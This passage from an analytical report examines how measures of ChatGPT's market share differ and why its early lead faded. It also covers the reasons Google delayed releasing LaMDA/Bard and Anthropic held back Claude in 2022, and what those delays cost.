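| April 2026 | – | 54.7% |
| May 2026 | 52.7% | 53.7% |
| July 2026 | – | 55.3% |
| September 2026 | 56.4% | 57.4% |
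| October 2026 | – | 56.6% |

The reported figures do not form a single consistent series. PPC Land (2026) reported that Similarweb's June 2026 edition covers seven named chatbots and an "Other" group. Similarweb also seems to have revised its older numbers, since ChatGPT's share for June 2025 is 78.3 percent in the January edition but 76.4 percent for about the same time in the June edition. The September figure, from Infobae (2026), apparently includes a little traffic from other sites. Infobae also gives Microsoft's Copilot a 1.5 percent share, about twice its share in Momentic's data.

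Momentic divides ChatGPT's visits by the total for the same seven sites every month, so its column is safer for comparing months. The two columns differ by a percentage point or less wherever both have a figure, and both show ChatGPT regaining 3.7 points between May and September 2026. Joining the reported figures is therefore reasonable for tracking large movements, but not changes of a point or two.

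January 2025 is harder to rely on, because Momentic has no figure for it and ChatGPT's share dropped by 11 points the following month. The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* (2026) gives a share of 75.7 percent for February. Most of the drop was due to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that briefly took 12 percent of visits after its launch. ChatGPT then recovered somewhat and held 78 to 79 percent until August 2025, so nearly all of its lasting decline came in the nine months after that.

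### Why other measures range from 45 to 95 percent

| Measured by | What it counts | ChatGPT's share | Which chatbots it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarweb (Momentic) | Browser visits to seven sites | 56.6%, October 2026 | Those that people use in a browser, such as Gemini |
| Sensor Tower | People who use a chatbot at least once a month | 46.4%, May 2026 | Those with many occasional users |
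| Graphite | Web visits plus phone-app sessions, for six chatbots | 81.4%, July to September 2026 | Those that people open often on a phone, above all ChatGPT |
| Apptopia | Phone apps only | 45.3%, January 2026 | Those with popular apps, such as Grok |
| Comscore | Prompts from a panel of volunteers | 50%, June 2026 | Those with talkative users |
| BrightEdge | Clicks from chatbots to other websites | 95.1%, August 2026 | Those that offer many links |

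Among the firms that cover both websites and apps, Sensor Tower and Graphite have the figures that differ most. Sensor Tower counts a person who uses ChatGPT on both a phone and a laptop as one user, according to Digital Applied (2026). But it apparently counts a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini as one user of each. If someone opens ChatGPT 50 times a month and Gemini once, Sensor Tower would record an even split of one user each, while Graphite would record 50 of the 51 sessions, or 98 percent, for ChatGPT.

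Graphite's total also depends heavily on phones. Graphite estimated 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), and visits to ChatGPT's website were only about a tenth of that. Gemini had 5 percent of all sessions in Graphite's data and Claude had 6.8 percent, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). Gemini's share is somewhat under 4 billion sessions a month, compared with 2.6 billion visits to its website. Counting only browser visits therefore leaves out most of ChatGPT's use but much less of Gemini's.

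Graphite's method also has problems. A web visit ends after 30 minutes without activity, while an app session is a period in which someone has the app open. Someone who checks ChatGPT five times in twenty minutes may therefore produce five sessions in the app but only one visit in a browser. Graphite compared Similarweb's web estimates with real traffic for eight sites and found that they mostly moved together, but it could not check the app data this way. Its count leaves out desktop apps, for which it found no reliable data, according to Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026). Much of Gemini's use also happens inside Android, Google's search app and its office software, and if Graphite misses that use, its figure for Gemini is too low. Graphite sells services that help companies appear in chatbots' answers, and its chief executive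 acknowledged that he gains if people think AI is large and growing.

Clicks from a chatbot to other websites are poor evidence of how much people use it. Clubic's *ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA* (2026) reported BrightEdge's estimate that ChatGPT accounted for 95.1 percent of such traffic from AI systems, but Graphite had found 60 percent a month earlier. Statcounter's often-quoted figures show ChatGPT's share falling from 80 to 52 percent between September and October 2026, while its share of web visits changed by less than a percentage point. Momentic thinks Statcounter is also counting clicks to other sites.

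The measures of actual use all show that ChatGPT's share fell. Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026) reports that its share of prompts on a panel of between 500,000 and 1 million people dropped from 70 percent to 50 percent in the first half of 2026. Even in Graphite's data, ChatGPT's sessions grew by 24 percent in the year to September 2026 while the total for the six chatbots grew by 37 percent, so its share of sessions must have been about 89 percent a year earlier.

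### How fast the lead faded

The previous section's model gives the half-life of a lead from two readings of the leader's excess share. Suppose that ChatGPT would have a third of the market without its head start, as one of three equal leaders. Its excess was then 86.6 − 33.3 = 53.3 points in January 2025 and 64.6 − 33.3 = 31.3 points a year later. The half-life of the lead is

12 × ln 2 / ln(53.3/31.3) ≈ 16 months

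Nobody can observe the share ChatGPT would have had without its head start, so the table repeats the calculation for other possible values. It also extends each curve to the dates of the two later figures.

| Assumed share without a head start | Half-life | Predicted share, late May 2026 | Predicted share, mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28 months | 58% | 53% |
| 20% | 21 months | 59% | 54% |
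| 33.3% | 16 months | 59% | 55% |
| 50% | 9 months | 60% | 58% |
| 60% | 5 months | 62% | 61% |
| *Reported by Similarweb* | | *53%* | *56%* |

A higher assumed share gives a shorter half-life because it means ChatGPT had already lost most of its excess by January 2026. If newcomers would pick ChatGPT half the time anyway, only 14.6 points of that excess remained.

The choice of dates matters about as much. Keeping the assumption of one third but starting a month later, after DeepSeek's launch, gives a half-life of 21 months. Measuring from August 2025 to the low point in May 2026 gives 8 months. The choice of measure matters most. ChatGPT's share of phone-app use fell from 69.1 to 45.3 percent in the year to January 2026, according to Apptopia data reported in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026). That gives a half-life of less than 8 months,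 while Graphite's session data give more than four years. A developer estimating how long a late release would hurt it could therefore get either result, depending on the measure.

The formula also accounts only for the passage of time, although rivals improved their products and Google offered Gemini to people who already used its other services. According to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), Gemini took most of the 23 points that ChatGPT lost in the year to May 2026, and Claude took about 7. To the extent that people left for a better or more convenient product, ChatGPT's head start was fading more slowly than these half-lives suggest. But OpenAI was also improving ChatGPT, which would hide some of the fading.

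None of the curves fits what happened in 2026. ChatGPT's share fell faster than any of them in the spring and then rose for four months in a row. The model cannot reproduce that rise because it allows an excess to shrink at different speeds but not to grow. The September prediction that assumes a share of a third comes within about a point of the reported figure, but only because the model's errors on the decline and the rise roughly cancel out.

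Between May and October 2026, ChatGPT's website gained 483 million monthly visits, more than the seven sites' combined gain, while Gemini's lost 266 million. BrightEdge credited the improvements OpenAI had made since December 2025, when chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3. BrightEdge relied on clicks to other sites, so its explanation is only a plausible guess. But a head start in 2022 cannot explain why use shifted back toward ChatGPT in the summer of 2026, so some of ChatGPT's position evidently depends on what it offers now, and OpenAI can lose or regain that part within months.

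### What keeps people with ChatGPT

For more than three years, Similarweb wrote, "ChatGPT" was "practically shorthand for generative AI". Such a name helps mostly with newcomers, who may look for "ChatGPT" when they want any chatbot. This resembles the effect Carpenter and Nakamoto described, in which people judge later products by the first one they knew. Many people were new to chatbots in this period. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* reports that, across 37 countries, the average share of people using one of the three main chatbots' websites rose from 18 to 28 percent in the year to January 2026. The share of visitors aged 35 or over rose from 38 percent in February 2024 to 48 percent two years later, according to the same paper.

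ChatGPT's name did not bring it all of the new use. On the web, rivals gained over 2 billion monthly visits in the year to October 2026, while ChatGPT gained none. Across the web and apps, ChatGPT accounted for 59 percent of the sessions added in the year to September, Search Engine Journal reported. That is a majority, but it is well below ChatGPT's share of all sessions, and this gap is the sign of a fading lead described in the previous section.

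Habit is easier to measure, through how often users return. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's app has the highest share of monthly users who return on a given day. In September 2026, the average visitor to ChatGPT's website came back 12 times, compared with about 8 times for Gemini and Claude. But these figures don't show whether people return out of habit or because ChatGPT is better. An earlier release also does not always bring higher retention. Claude reached the public months after Bard, now called Gemini, yet a slightly higher share of Claude's monthly app users return each day. Sensor Tower found that Claude was close to matching ChatGPT's retention.

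Saved memory and chat history could discourage users from leaving ChatGPT, even those who would now prefer a rival. A chatbot that remembers a user's job, writing style and unfinished projects can give more useful answers than one that starts with nothing, and the difference grows with every month of use. Memory would therefore do most to keep ChatGPT's longest-standing and heaviest users, and little to attract new ones. The flat visits to ChatGPT's website are consistent with this, since existing users could have stayed while new use went elsewhere, but they are equally consistent with ordinary habit. A better test would compare how many users leave when they have memory switched on with how many similar users leave when they have it off.

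The phone app may be OpenAI's strongest advantage in keeping users. A person using a browser can try another chatbot in a new tab, while trying another app means finding and installing it. Similarweb concluded that ChatGPT was keeping its market position better in its app than on its website, partly for this reason. In Graphite's earlier data, 83 percent of AI use worldwide took place in phone apps.

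ChatGPT's head start was also longer on phones than on the web. According to Graphite, ChatGPT's iPhone app launched in May 2023, Gemini's in February 2024 and Claude's in May 2024. ChatGPT was thus nine months ahead of Google and a year ahead of Anthropic, compared with less than eight months on the web by any definition. If people who installed ChatGPT first tended to stay, this later gap might have hurt the rivals more than the delay of 2022. The gap came after both companies had released their chatbots, so neither was keeping a whole system from the public.

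The evidence from apps is mixed. According to Apptopia, ChatGPT lost share faster among apps than on the web in 2025, while Gemini rose to 25.2 percent and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, rose to 15.2 percent.

### What makes leaving easier

Many people use another chatbot without giving up ChatGPT. By January 2026, one in five AI users had more than one chatbot app, Nolan reported from Apptopia's data. Salience cites Similarweb figures of 494 million users for ChatGPT, 310 million for Gemini and 86 million for Claude, with 29 million people using all three. About 6 percent of ChatGPT's users therefore use all three, while at least a third of Claude's users also use ChatGPT. The OECD.AI team left smaller chatbots out of its count because people who use one almost always use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude too.

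Multi-homing helps a late firm, which can start with one task, such as programming, and grow from there. But it also makes the firm's gains less secure, because users can switch back just as easily. In the spring of 2026, shortly before ChatGPT began to recover, BrightEdge noticed users moving quickly to whichever chatbot had the most advanced model.

Tools for importing chat history would make ChatGPT's memory less of a reason to stay, because users could copy their saved preferences and old conversations into a rival chatbot. They would still have to move their data and learn a different product, but that is probably little trouble for most people. Such tools should help late firms most with long-standing users, who are otherwise the hardest to win. A sudden rise in a rival's traffic after it introduced one would be some evidence that the tool attracted users, though rivals often release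 new models and advertise at the same time.

In February 2026, OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of Defense, which gave users a reason to leave ChatGPT that was unrelated to the product itself. Sensor Tower recorded a significant spike in ChatGPT uninstalls, ETV Bharat reported. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Claude rose to first place in Apple's US app store, according to Infobae. Visits to Claude's website rose from 290 million in February to 614 million in March.

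However, Claude's total gain in visits that month equaled about 6 percent of ChatGPT's February visits. Even if all of it came from ChatGPT, most of ChatGPT's users stayed. Average daily visits to ChatGPT's website were also about 6 percent lower in May than in February, and then recovered. Sensor Tower counted a record number of ChatGPT users in May, after the uninstalls.

Advertising, as well as the Pentagon agreement, pushed people toward Claude that season. Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials in February that promoted Claude as free of ads, just as OpenAI began to show ads to people who used ChatGPT without paying. By May an average of 17 percent of ChatGPT's daily users saw ads. Showing users ads is like raising their price, which is roughly what Klemperer's theory of switching costs predicts a leading firm will do. ChatGPT's share rose in the months after May, so the ads do not seem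 to have driven many people away.

### Bing Chat as a test

Bing Chat, which Microsoft later renamed Copilot, launched ten weeks after ChatGPT. It had GPT-4 five weeks before ChatGPT did, and Microsoft could promote it in Windows and the Edge browser, so it should have done well if being early were only a small advantage.

Copilot's share of web visits fell from 1.3 percent in February 2025 to 0.7 percent in October 2026, according to Momentic. It received 80 million visits that October, about one for every 75 to ChatGPT. PPC Land reported no meaningful growth in Copilot's share over the year to May 2026, even though Copilot is built into Windows and Office.

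Web visits understate Copilot's use more than any other chatbot's, because most people use it inside Windows, Edge and Microsoft's office software. But the number of Americans using the Microsoft 365 Copilot app each month fell by 31 percent between June 2025 and May 2026, while ChatGPT's app grew, Salience reported. Copilot is relatively more popular with older people. The OECD.AI team suggested that employer-paid subscriptions and links built into other Microsoft products might be the reason, which would mean that some users did not really choose Copilot.

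Bing Chat had disadvantages besides launching ten weeks after ChatGPT, so that delay alone may not have decided the market. It opened with a waiting list, so many people could not try it while it still had the better model. It was also part of a search engine that most people did not use, while ChatGPT was a separate product with one obvious purpose. And Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, so it stood to gain from ChatGPT's success and had less reason than Google to compete with it.

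Google's experience is the best evidence that the ten-week lag does not explain Copilot's small share of web visits. Bard opened even later than Bing Chat and with a weaker model, yet in October 2026 Gemini had 24.7 percent of visits, about 33 times as many as Copilot.

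## Google's LaMDA, Bard and Gemini

Google had a chatbot for about three years before it opened Bard to the public in March 2023. It had long cited safety and quality as reasons for keeping the chatbot closed, but it announced Bard within ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Bard, later renamed Gemini, stayed far behind ChatGPT for two years, but its use grew quickly in 2025 and 2026.

### What Google had before ChatGPT

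Much of the early history comes from Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a copy of a March 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer working on YouTube, started a chatbot as a side project around 2018. In a 2020 research paper, Google called it Meena and said it was trained on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation. The team wanted to offer Meena to outsiders in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, an early text generator, but Google's leaders refused.

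Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Starting in 2020, Shazeer and De Freitas tried to put it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives would not release even a public demo.

Google showed recorded LaMDA conversations at its May 2021 conference and considered releasing a version at the next one, in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, the engineer who claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company dropped the plan when his claim caused controversy among staff. Outsiders who tried LaMDA in the AI Test Kitchen app in August 2022 could use it only in structured scenarios, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. They could not ask it whatever they liked, as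 people later could with ChatGPT.

### Why Google kept it closed

Google's leaders turned down Meena because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020. Google had adopted those principles in 2018, after staff protested against a military contract. Some employees also remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had goaded into supporting Hitler in 2016. A Google spokesman told the *Journal* only that the company had barred wider releases "for various reasons".

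Four weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Zoubin Ghahramani, Google's vice president of research, said in an interview that Google would not yet let people mass-produce generated text and images "without any controls". He did not think it would be "responsible for us to be the people driving that" (quoted in O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*).

In December 2022, a week or two after ChatGPT appeared, employees asked at a staff meeting whether Google had missed its chance. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI chief Jeff Dean said Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". Dean mentioned bias, toxicity and invented answers. People who caught a Google chatbot making things up might also stop trusting Google's search results,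 a risk that a start-up without a search engine did not face.

Some people at Google also feared that a chatbot would hurt the search business. Grant and Metz of the *New York Times* reported that digital ads brought in more than 80 percent of Google's revenue in 2021, and that chatbots were poorly suited to showing ads. A person who gets a complete answer has little reason to click on an advertiser's link. Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google before founding the start-up Inflection AI, recalled that about half the people there were "brutal skeptics". He said in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* that they thought LaMDA would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine search.

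According to Business Insider (2023), Shazeer thought Google didn't expect a chatbot to become popular enough to justify the risk to its reputation. In *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), he said there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". Pichai's comments also suggest that Google underestimated the demand. In Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), he called the public's response to ChatGPT a surprise and said Google had perhaps looked more at where such models go wrong. The interviewers pointed out that he had not named OpenAI when asked about Google's competitors in September 2022.

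### How far this was a safety delay

Most of these explanations date from after ChatGPT's success, when each speaker had an interest in how people understood the delay. Pichai looks better if Google was careful rather than slow. Shazeer and Suleyman had left to start competing companies, so they had reason to describe Google as timid. Ghahramani's interview is the strongest evidence of a real safety motive, because he gave it before the delay had become embarrassing. Nemade's account supports his, although Nemade gave it three years after the event.

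Pichai has been less definite about the reason for the delay than the headlines about him. When Hard Fork asked him in March 2023 how much of it was about safety and how much was about the product, he answered, "It's tough to say." PPC Land reported that in April 2026 he said on another podcast that the internal version of LaMDA was "a lot more toxic" and that Google had "a higher bar, maybe" for acceptable product quality. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) presented this as a decision to delay for safety, but also reported his explanation that LaMDA had not had enough reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it.

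LaMDA may also have been less ready than its inventors thought. O'Brien reported that the novelist Robin Sloan tested a writing assistant built on it and found it of little use. Google's spokesman told the *Journal* that there was a large gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day. If LaMDA was not ready, some of the wait was ordinary development time, and a release in 2021 might have attracted far fewer people than ChatGPT did.

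Competition largely determined when Google ended the delay. Google had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, but it did not claim that LaMDA had passed a decisive test between ChatGPT's launch and Bard's announcement. It told the *Journal* that it often reassesses the conditions for a release and that, with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

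The earlier worry could still have been sincere. Once anyone could get false or offensive text from ChatGPT, keeping LaMDA closed prevented less harm than before and put Google at a greater disadvantage. Ghahramani had not wanted Google to lead the way, and after ChatGPT's release it no longer would. Google also started with testers and a small model, and Pichai said he wanted to be sure the company could handle a more capable one before releasing it.

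Google's wait was partly a safety delay, but Google did not knowingly give up a large market to protect the public. Concerns about harm and about its own reputation were together enough to stop the product while Google expected little from it, but not once Google could see how valuable a chatbot was.

### What the wait cost

De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, to found the chatbot start-up Character.AI. Pichai had personally asked them to stay but would not promise to release LaMDA. Google later made a deal that brought both of them back, but it had to spend more than most start-ups ever raise. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that the start-up's investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the share price when they valued the company at $1 billion, which implies a value of about $2.5 billion.

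During the "code red" that followed ChatGPT's launch, Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products before its May 2023 conference, Grant and Metz reported. Pichai told Hard Fork that he had not issued the code red himself. If the Trust and Safety staff left other work unfinished, the rush may have undone some of the safety Google had gained by waiting.

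Google announced Bard on the eve of a Microsoft event about Bing, and its preview of the chatbot contained a factual error. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell sharply. Mollman (2023) described the demonstration as "demoralizing" and reported that employees questioned Pichai about it at a meeting in March. Microsoft's preview of its own chatbot contained errors too, but Google had more to lose because people relied on its search engine for facts. The mistake resulted from haste, so it counts as a harm from the delay only because the delay had caused that haste.

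A fall in the share price shows what investors feared, which may never happen. Alphabet traded near $150 in the spring and summer of 2025, when the common view, in Pichai's words, was that "Search is cooked". In October 2026 it traded at $295.20, even after falling about 9 percent in an hour on disappointing results, according to the Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Much of that rise has little to do with chatbots, since Google's cloud revenue had doubled in a year.

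Search, the business Google had most wanted to protect, was still growing in the third quarter of 2026. It brought in $63.35 billion, 12 percent more than a year earlier but less than analysts expected, according to Infobae's *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* reported that Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years and credited AI features. Up to that point, neither ChatGPT nor Google's own chatbot had done the damage that people at Google feared in 2022.

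### From Bard to a billion users

Pichai told Hard Fork that by launching Bard on a small model, Google had entered a "souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars. The table below shows the chatbot's later growth, using Google's own user counts. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini surges past 650 million users as AI race heats up* (2025) gives three of the four counts for 2025, and Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each* (2026) gives the counts for May 2025 and May 2026. The February 2026 count is from Ammon News' *Google’s Gemini app has surpassed 750M monthly active users*, and July's is from The Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Google announced the billionth user in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). Because Google tends to announce round numbers, the monthly gains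 are approximate.

| Date | Monthly users | Average gain per month since the previous count | Models | Placement and features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | No count | – | Bard opens on a small LaMDA | A separate website |
| March 2025 | 350 million | – | Gemini 2.5 begins to appear | Phone apps |
| May 2025 | 400 million | 25 million | Gemini 2.5 | No major change |
| July 2025 | 450 million | 25 million | Gemini 2.5 | No major change |
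| October 2025 | 650 million | 67 million | No new flagship | Nano Banana image tool |
| February 2026 | 750 million | 25 million | Gemini 3, from November | No major change |
| May 2026 | 900 million | 50 million | Gemini 3 | No major change |
| July 2026 | 950 million | 25 million | Flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro late | Daily Brief and Spark, a personal assistant |
| August 2026 | Over 1 billion | 50 million | Gemini 3.5 Pro still late | Gemini in Chrome on Android; more voice tools in Workspace |
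| October 2026 | 1 billion, repeated | – | Gemini 4 Argon | Not reported |

**Image features.** Gemini gained users fastest between July and October 2025, when it had a popular new image tool, Nano Banana, but no new flagship model. Pichai attributed the growth partly to that tool. TecnoAndroid's *Google Gemini raggiunge 650 milioni di utenti* (2025) credits it with more than 23 million new users, about a ninth of the 200 million that Gemini gained. At the earlier pace of 25 million a month, Gemini would have gained 75 million, about 125 million fewer than it did. Nano Banana may account for more of that difference than the 23 million, because some people may have heard about it from friends and tried the app later.

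Pichai said on a podcast, according to PPC Land, that outsiders first recognized Google as a leader in AI models with Gemini 2.5. He called the November 2025 launch of Gemini 3 "a major milestone", but the Gemini app gained users more slowly in the months around that launch than in the autumn. Better models may have affected how often people used the app more than how many people used it. Its daily users tripled in the year to July 2026 while its monthly users roughly doubled, so the share of monthly users who opened it on a given day rose by about 40 percent.

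Most people adopted Gemini because it was installed on their Android phones, according to Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app*. El Comercio's *La aplicación Gemini de Google cruza la barrera de los 1.000 millones* reported that Google also replaced Google Assistant with Gemini on Android. This was in effect what De Freitas and Shazeer had proposed in 2020. Assistant had more than 500 million monthly users that year, so a large part of Gemini's billion could be people who used to ask Assistant about the weather and now ask Gemini. The Free Press Journal's *'Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever'* also attributes Gemini's adoption to its integration into Search and the office software Workspace. Google separately counts people who use AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of Search.

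The effects of placement and quality are easiest to separate in the summer of 2026. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but had not released it by mid-August, while rivals had launched models that many considered stronger, according to Gulf News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant hits 1 billion users*. Gemini still grew from 900 million monthly users in May to over a billion in August, but visits to its website fell between May and October. Most likely, Android and other Google products kept bringing in new users, while people choosing a chatbot in a browser increasingly went elsewhere.

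Building an assistant into existing products is not enough to win users, as Microsoft found with Copilot in Windows and Office. Some of Gemini's use also does not depend on such placement. More than 100 million people use Gemini on Apple's mobile devices, where Google cannot make it the built-in assistant. They are only a tenth of Gemini's users, but would be a very large audience for a start-up.

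### Could anyone catch OpenAI?

ITPro summarized Suleyman's view as there being "no catching" OpenAI after ChatGPT's success, but he made the narrower claim that "all bets were off" by the time Inflection released its chatbot, after ChatGPT. Inflection had raised $1.5 billion and built a cluster of 22,000 advanced AI chips, but it had no phones or search engine to reach people through. Suleyman left for Microsoft in early 2024. His experience at a late start-up offers little evidence about whether Google could catch up.

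Gemini's growth since 2025 suggests that ChatGPT's launch had not closed the market. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* reports that Gemini's share of web visits rose from 7.3 to 26.7 percent in a year, and describes Google as "almost certainly" directing people there from Android and Search. How close Google has come to ChatGPT depends on the measure. In May 2026 ChatGPT had about 1.2 times as many monthly users as Gemini and twice as many web visits. That summer it had about 16 times as many sessions by Graphite's count, which includes phone apps. Google had won back a large audience, though most of those people apparently used Gemini only occasionally or in ways Graphite could not measure.

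Gemini had only 7.3 percent of web visits more than two years after Bard opened, then gained 19 points in twelve months. This timing also casts doubt on habit as the main cause of Gemini's weak start. If people had stayed with ChatGPT mostly because they knew it first, Gemini should have gained share steadily from 2023 as new users arrived. The pattern fits improvements in Google's products better than the slow fading of a head start of a few months.

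The delay may still have contributed to those two weak years, because Google could not improve LaMDA with large-scale user feedback while the model was closed. Google's recovery suggests that a rich company can make up such a loss, but nobody knows how many users Google would have had if it had put LaMDA into Assistant in 2021.

### What a smaller firm can infer

Google could afford two years with a weaker chatbot because its other businesses paid for it. Alphabet invested $51.36 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly in data centers and AI chips, Infobae reported. At that rate, it would take less than three days to spend everything Inflection raised. The investment exceeded the cash Alphabet's businesses generated that quarter by about $9 billion, and the company still planned to spend more in 2027. Some of this capacity serves cloud customers, so not all of the spending went toward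 catching up with ChatGPT. But a start-up with the same shortfall would need new investors within weeks.

A start-up could build a better model or a popular image tool, as Google did, but it would have to persuade most users to install its app. Google's results on Apple devices show that people will install a late product, but not that an unknown company could get 100 million people to do so.

Releasing early would not necessarily save such a firm either. Character.AI released its chatbots in 2022, the same year as ChatGPT. By September 2023 it had millions of daily users, who spent an average of two hours a day on its service, according to its interviewer in *Universally Accessible Intelligence*. It had raised $193 million, yet when its founders returned to Google it stopped developing its own models and turned to free ones from other companies. Inflection, which released its chatbot late,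 also lost its leaders to a much larger company. For firms like these, the cost of developing new models may be a bigger threat than a few months' delay, though a delay makes it worse by postponing income that could help pay for them.

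## Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022

Google had income from search advertising while its chatbot was behind. Anthropic had no other business in 2022, so its decision not to release Claude that year is a harder test of how much a safety delay hurts a developer. Claude remained a minor consumer chatbot for three years, but by the summer of 2026 Anthropic apparently had more revenue than OpenAI, largely because of sales to businesses and programmers.

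### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic had about 40 staff when it raised $580 million in April 2022, and it planned to spend the money on computing for research into large models, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. By the summer it had a working chatbot. Employees debated on Slack whether to release it, according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic: The $1.5 Trillion Company That Let ChatGPT Go First*. Some feared that if Claude succeeded, other companies would rush out their own chatbots and spend less time testing later ones.

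Anthropic's explanation has since shifted in emphasis. In its March 2023 essay, Anthropic said it had decided to use Claude for safety research before offering it to the public. It gave this reason while discussing its wish not to speed up AI progress, but did not say outright in that passage that Claude might start a race. In 2024 Perrigo described the wait as time for more safety testing, and added that Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. By February 2026 the race had become the main reason. Amodei said on the podcast *WTF Is* that Anthropic had been "worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely, NDTV reported.

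These motives can coexist, but they lead to different delays. A company that is testing a model can release it once the model passes, while one that is trying not to start a race must wait until somebody else does. Amodei described the second kind of delay. He said that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic concluded that the race had begun and that it could release Claude too. If so, Anthropic deliberately gave up first place rather than losing it while running tests.

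Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and most of it dates from after the race had begun, when having tried to prevent one looked farsighted. In the same interview, Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive", which also makes the sacrifice more impressive. One outsider who spoke with him in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's launch, later recalled getting the impression that Anthropic would build the best models it could for research, but offer the public only second-best ones and let others move first. This is some independent support for the race motive, although the outsider wrote it down about a year or more after the conversation.

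Fear of starting a race also cannot explain the whole delay, because that reason disappeared when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic took another three and a half months to offer Claude to businesses and more than seven to open a public website. Singh wrote that partners such as Notion and the search engine DuckDuckGo were testing Claude for part of that time. Anthropic was also short of a major backer, because Sam Bankman-Fried, who had led its April funding round, lost his crypto exchange FTX to bankruptcy nineteen days before ChatGPT appeared. Ordinary product work, limited computing power or a preference for business customers could each explain some of the remaining months, and none of these is a safety reason.

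### Whether the wait slowed the race

Amodei told the podcast that "probably the world gained a few months". At most, it gained the time between the earliest date Anthropic could have released Claude and the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. That is about three months by Perrigo's date for the end of Claude's training, and six or more by Anthropic's. Both figures assume that Claude would have caused as much excitement as ChatGPT did. It might have attracted less attention because Anthropic was unknown, but OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to be a sensation.

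The gain would be smaller if Claude was already putting pressure on OpenAI. In an online discussion of Anthropic's essay, one reader suggested that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because its employees had found out what Claude could do, after someone saw or heard about a demonstration. The reader gave this only about a 30 percent chance, and it remains unconfirmed. OpenAI's low expectations for ChatGPT fit either explanation. A company might rush out a modest preview because it fears a rival, or release one casually because it doesn't expect much to happen.

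Another participant replied that Anthropic could have put pressure on OpenAI and still have shown restraint. They ranked a developer's choices by how much each speeds up the field, from least to most: not building a model, building one in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, showing it in public, and releasing it with a lot of publicity. If the rumor is true, Anthropic's choice falls in the middle of that list. Anthropic would also have lost out commercially, giving up early customers for a shorter delay in the race than it intended. A developer that holds back a model to avoid a race therefore has a good reason to keep the model's abilities secret too.

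Perrigo does not mention any particular fault that Anthropic found or fixed through additional testing during the delay. The clearest benefit he describes is to Anthropic's reputation, since many people concerned with AI safety took the decision as a sign that the company would put safety ahead of money and acclaim. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told Perrigo, "but it's not totally clear-cut."

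Anthropic later lost some of that goodwill. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the complaint that Anthropic's leaders had given investors and staff the impression they would release only second-best models, then changed course without clearly admitting it. On that view, the restraint of 2022 lasted less than two years. Amodei called that restraint a "one-time overhang", which suggests that he never saw it as a standing policy.

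### Claude among the general public

Amodei thinks Anthropic "probably" lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay. Claude did not come close to that lead in its first years. In May 2025, nearly two years after Anthropic opened its website to the public, Claude had 2 percent as much web traffic as ChatGPT, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*. Similarweb estimates that Claude's share of web visits stayed near 2 percent until late 2025 and then rose to 9.6 percent by September 2026.

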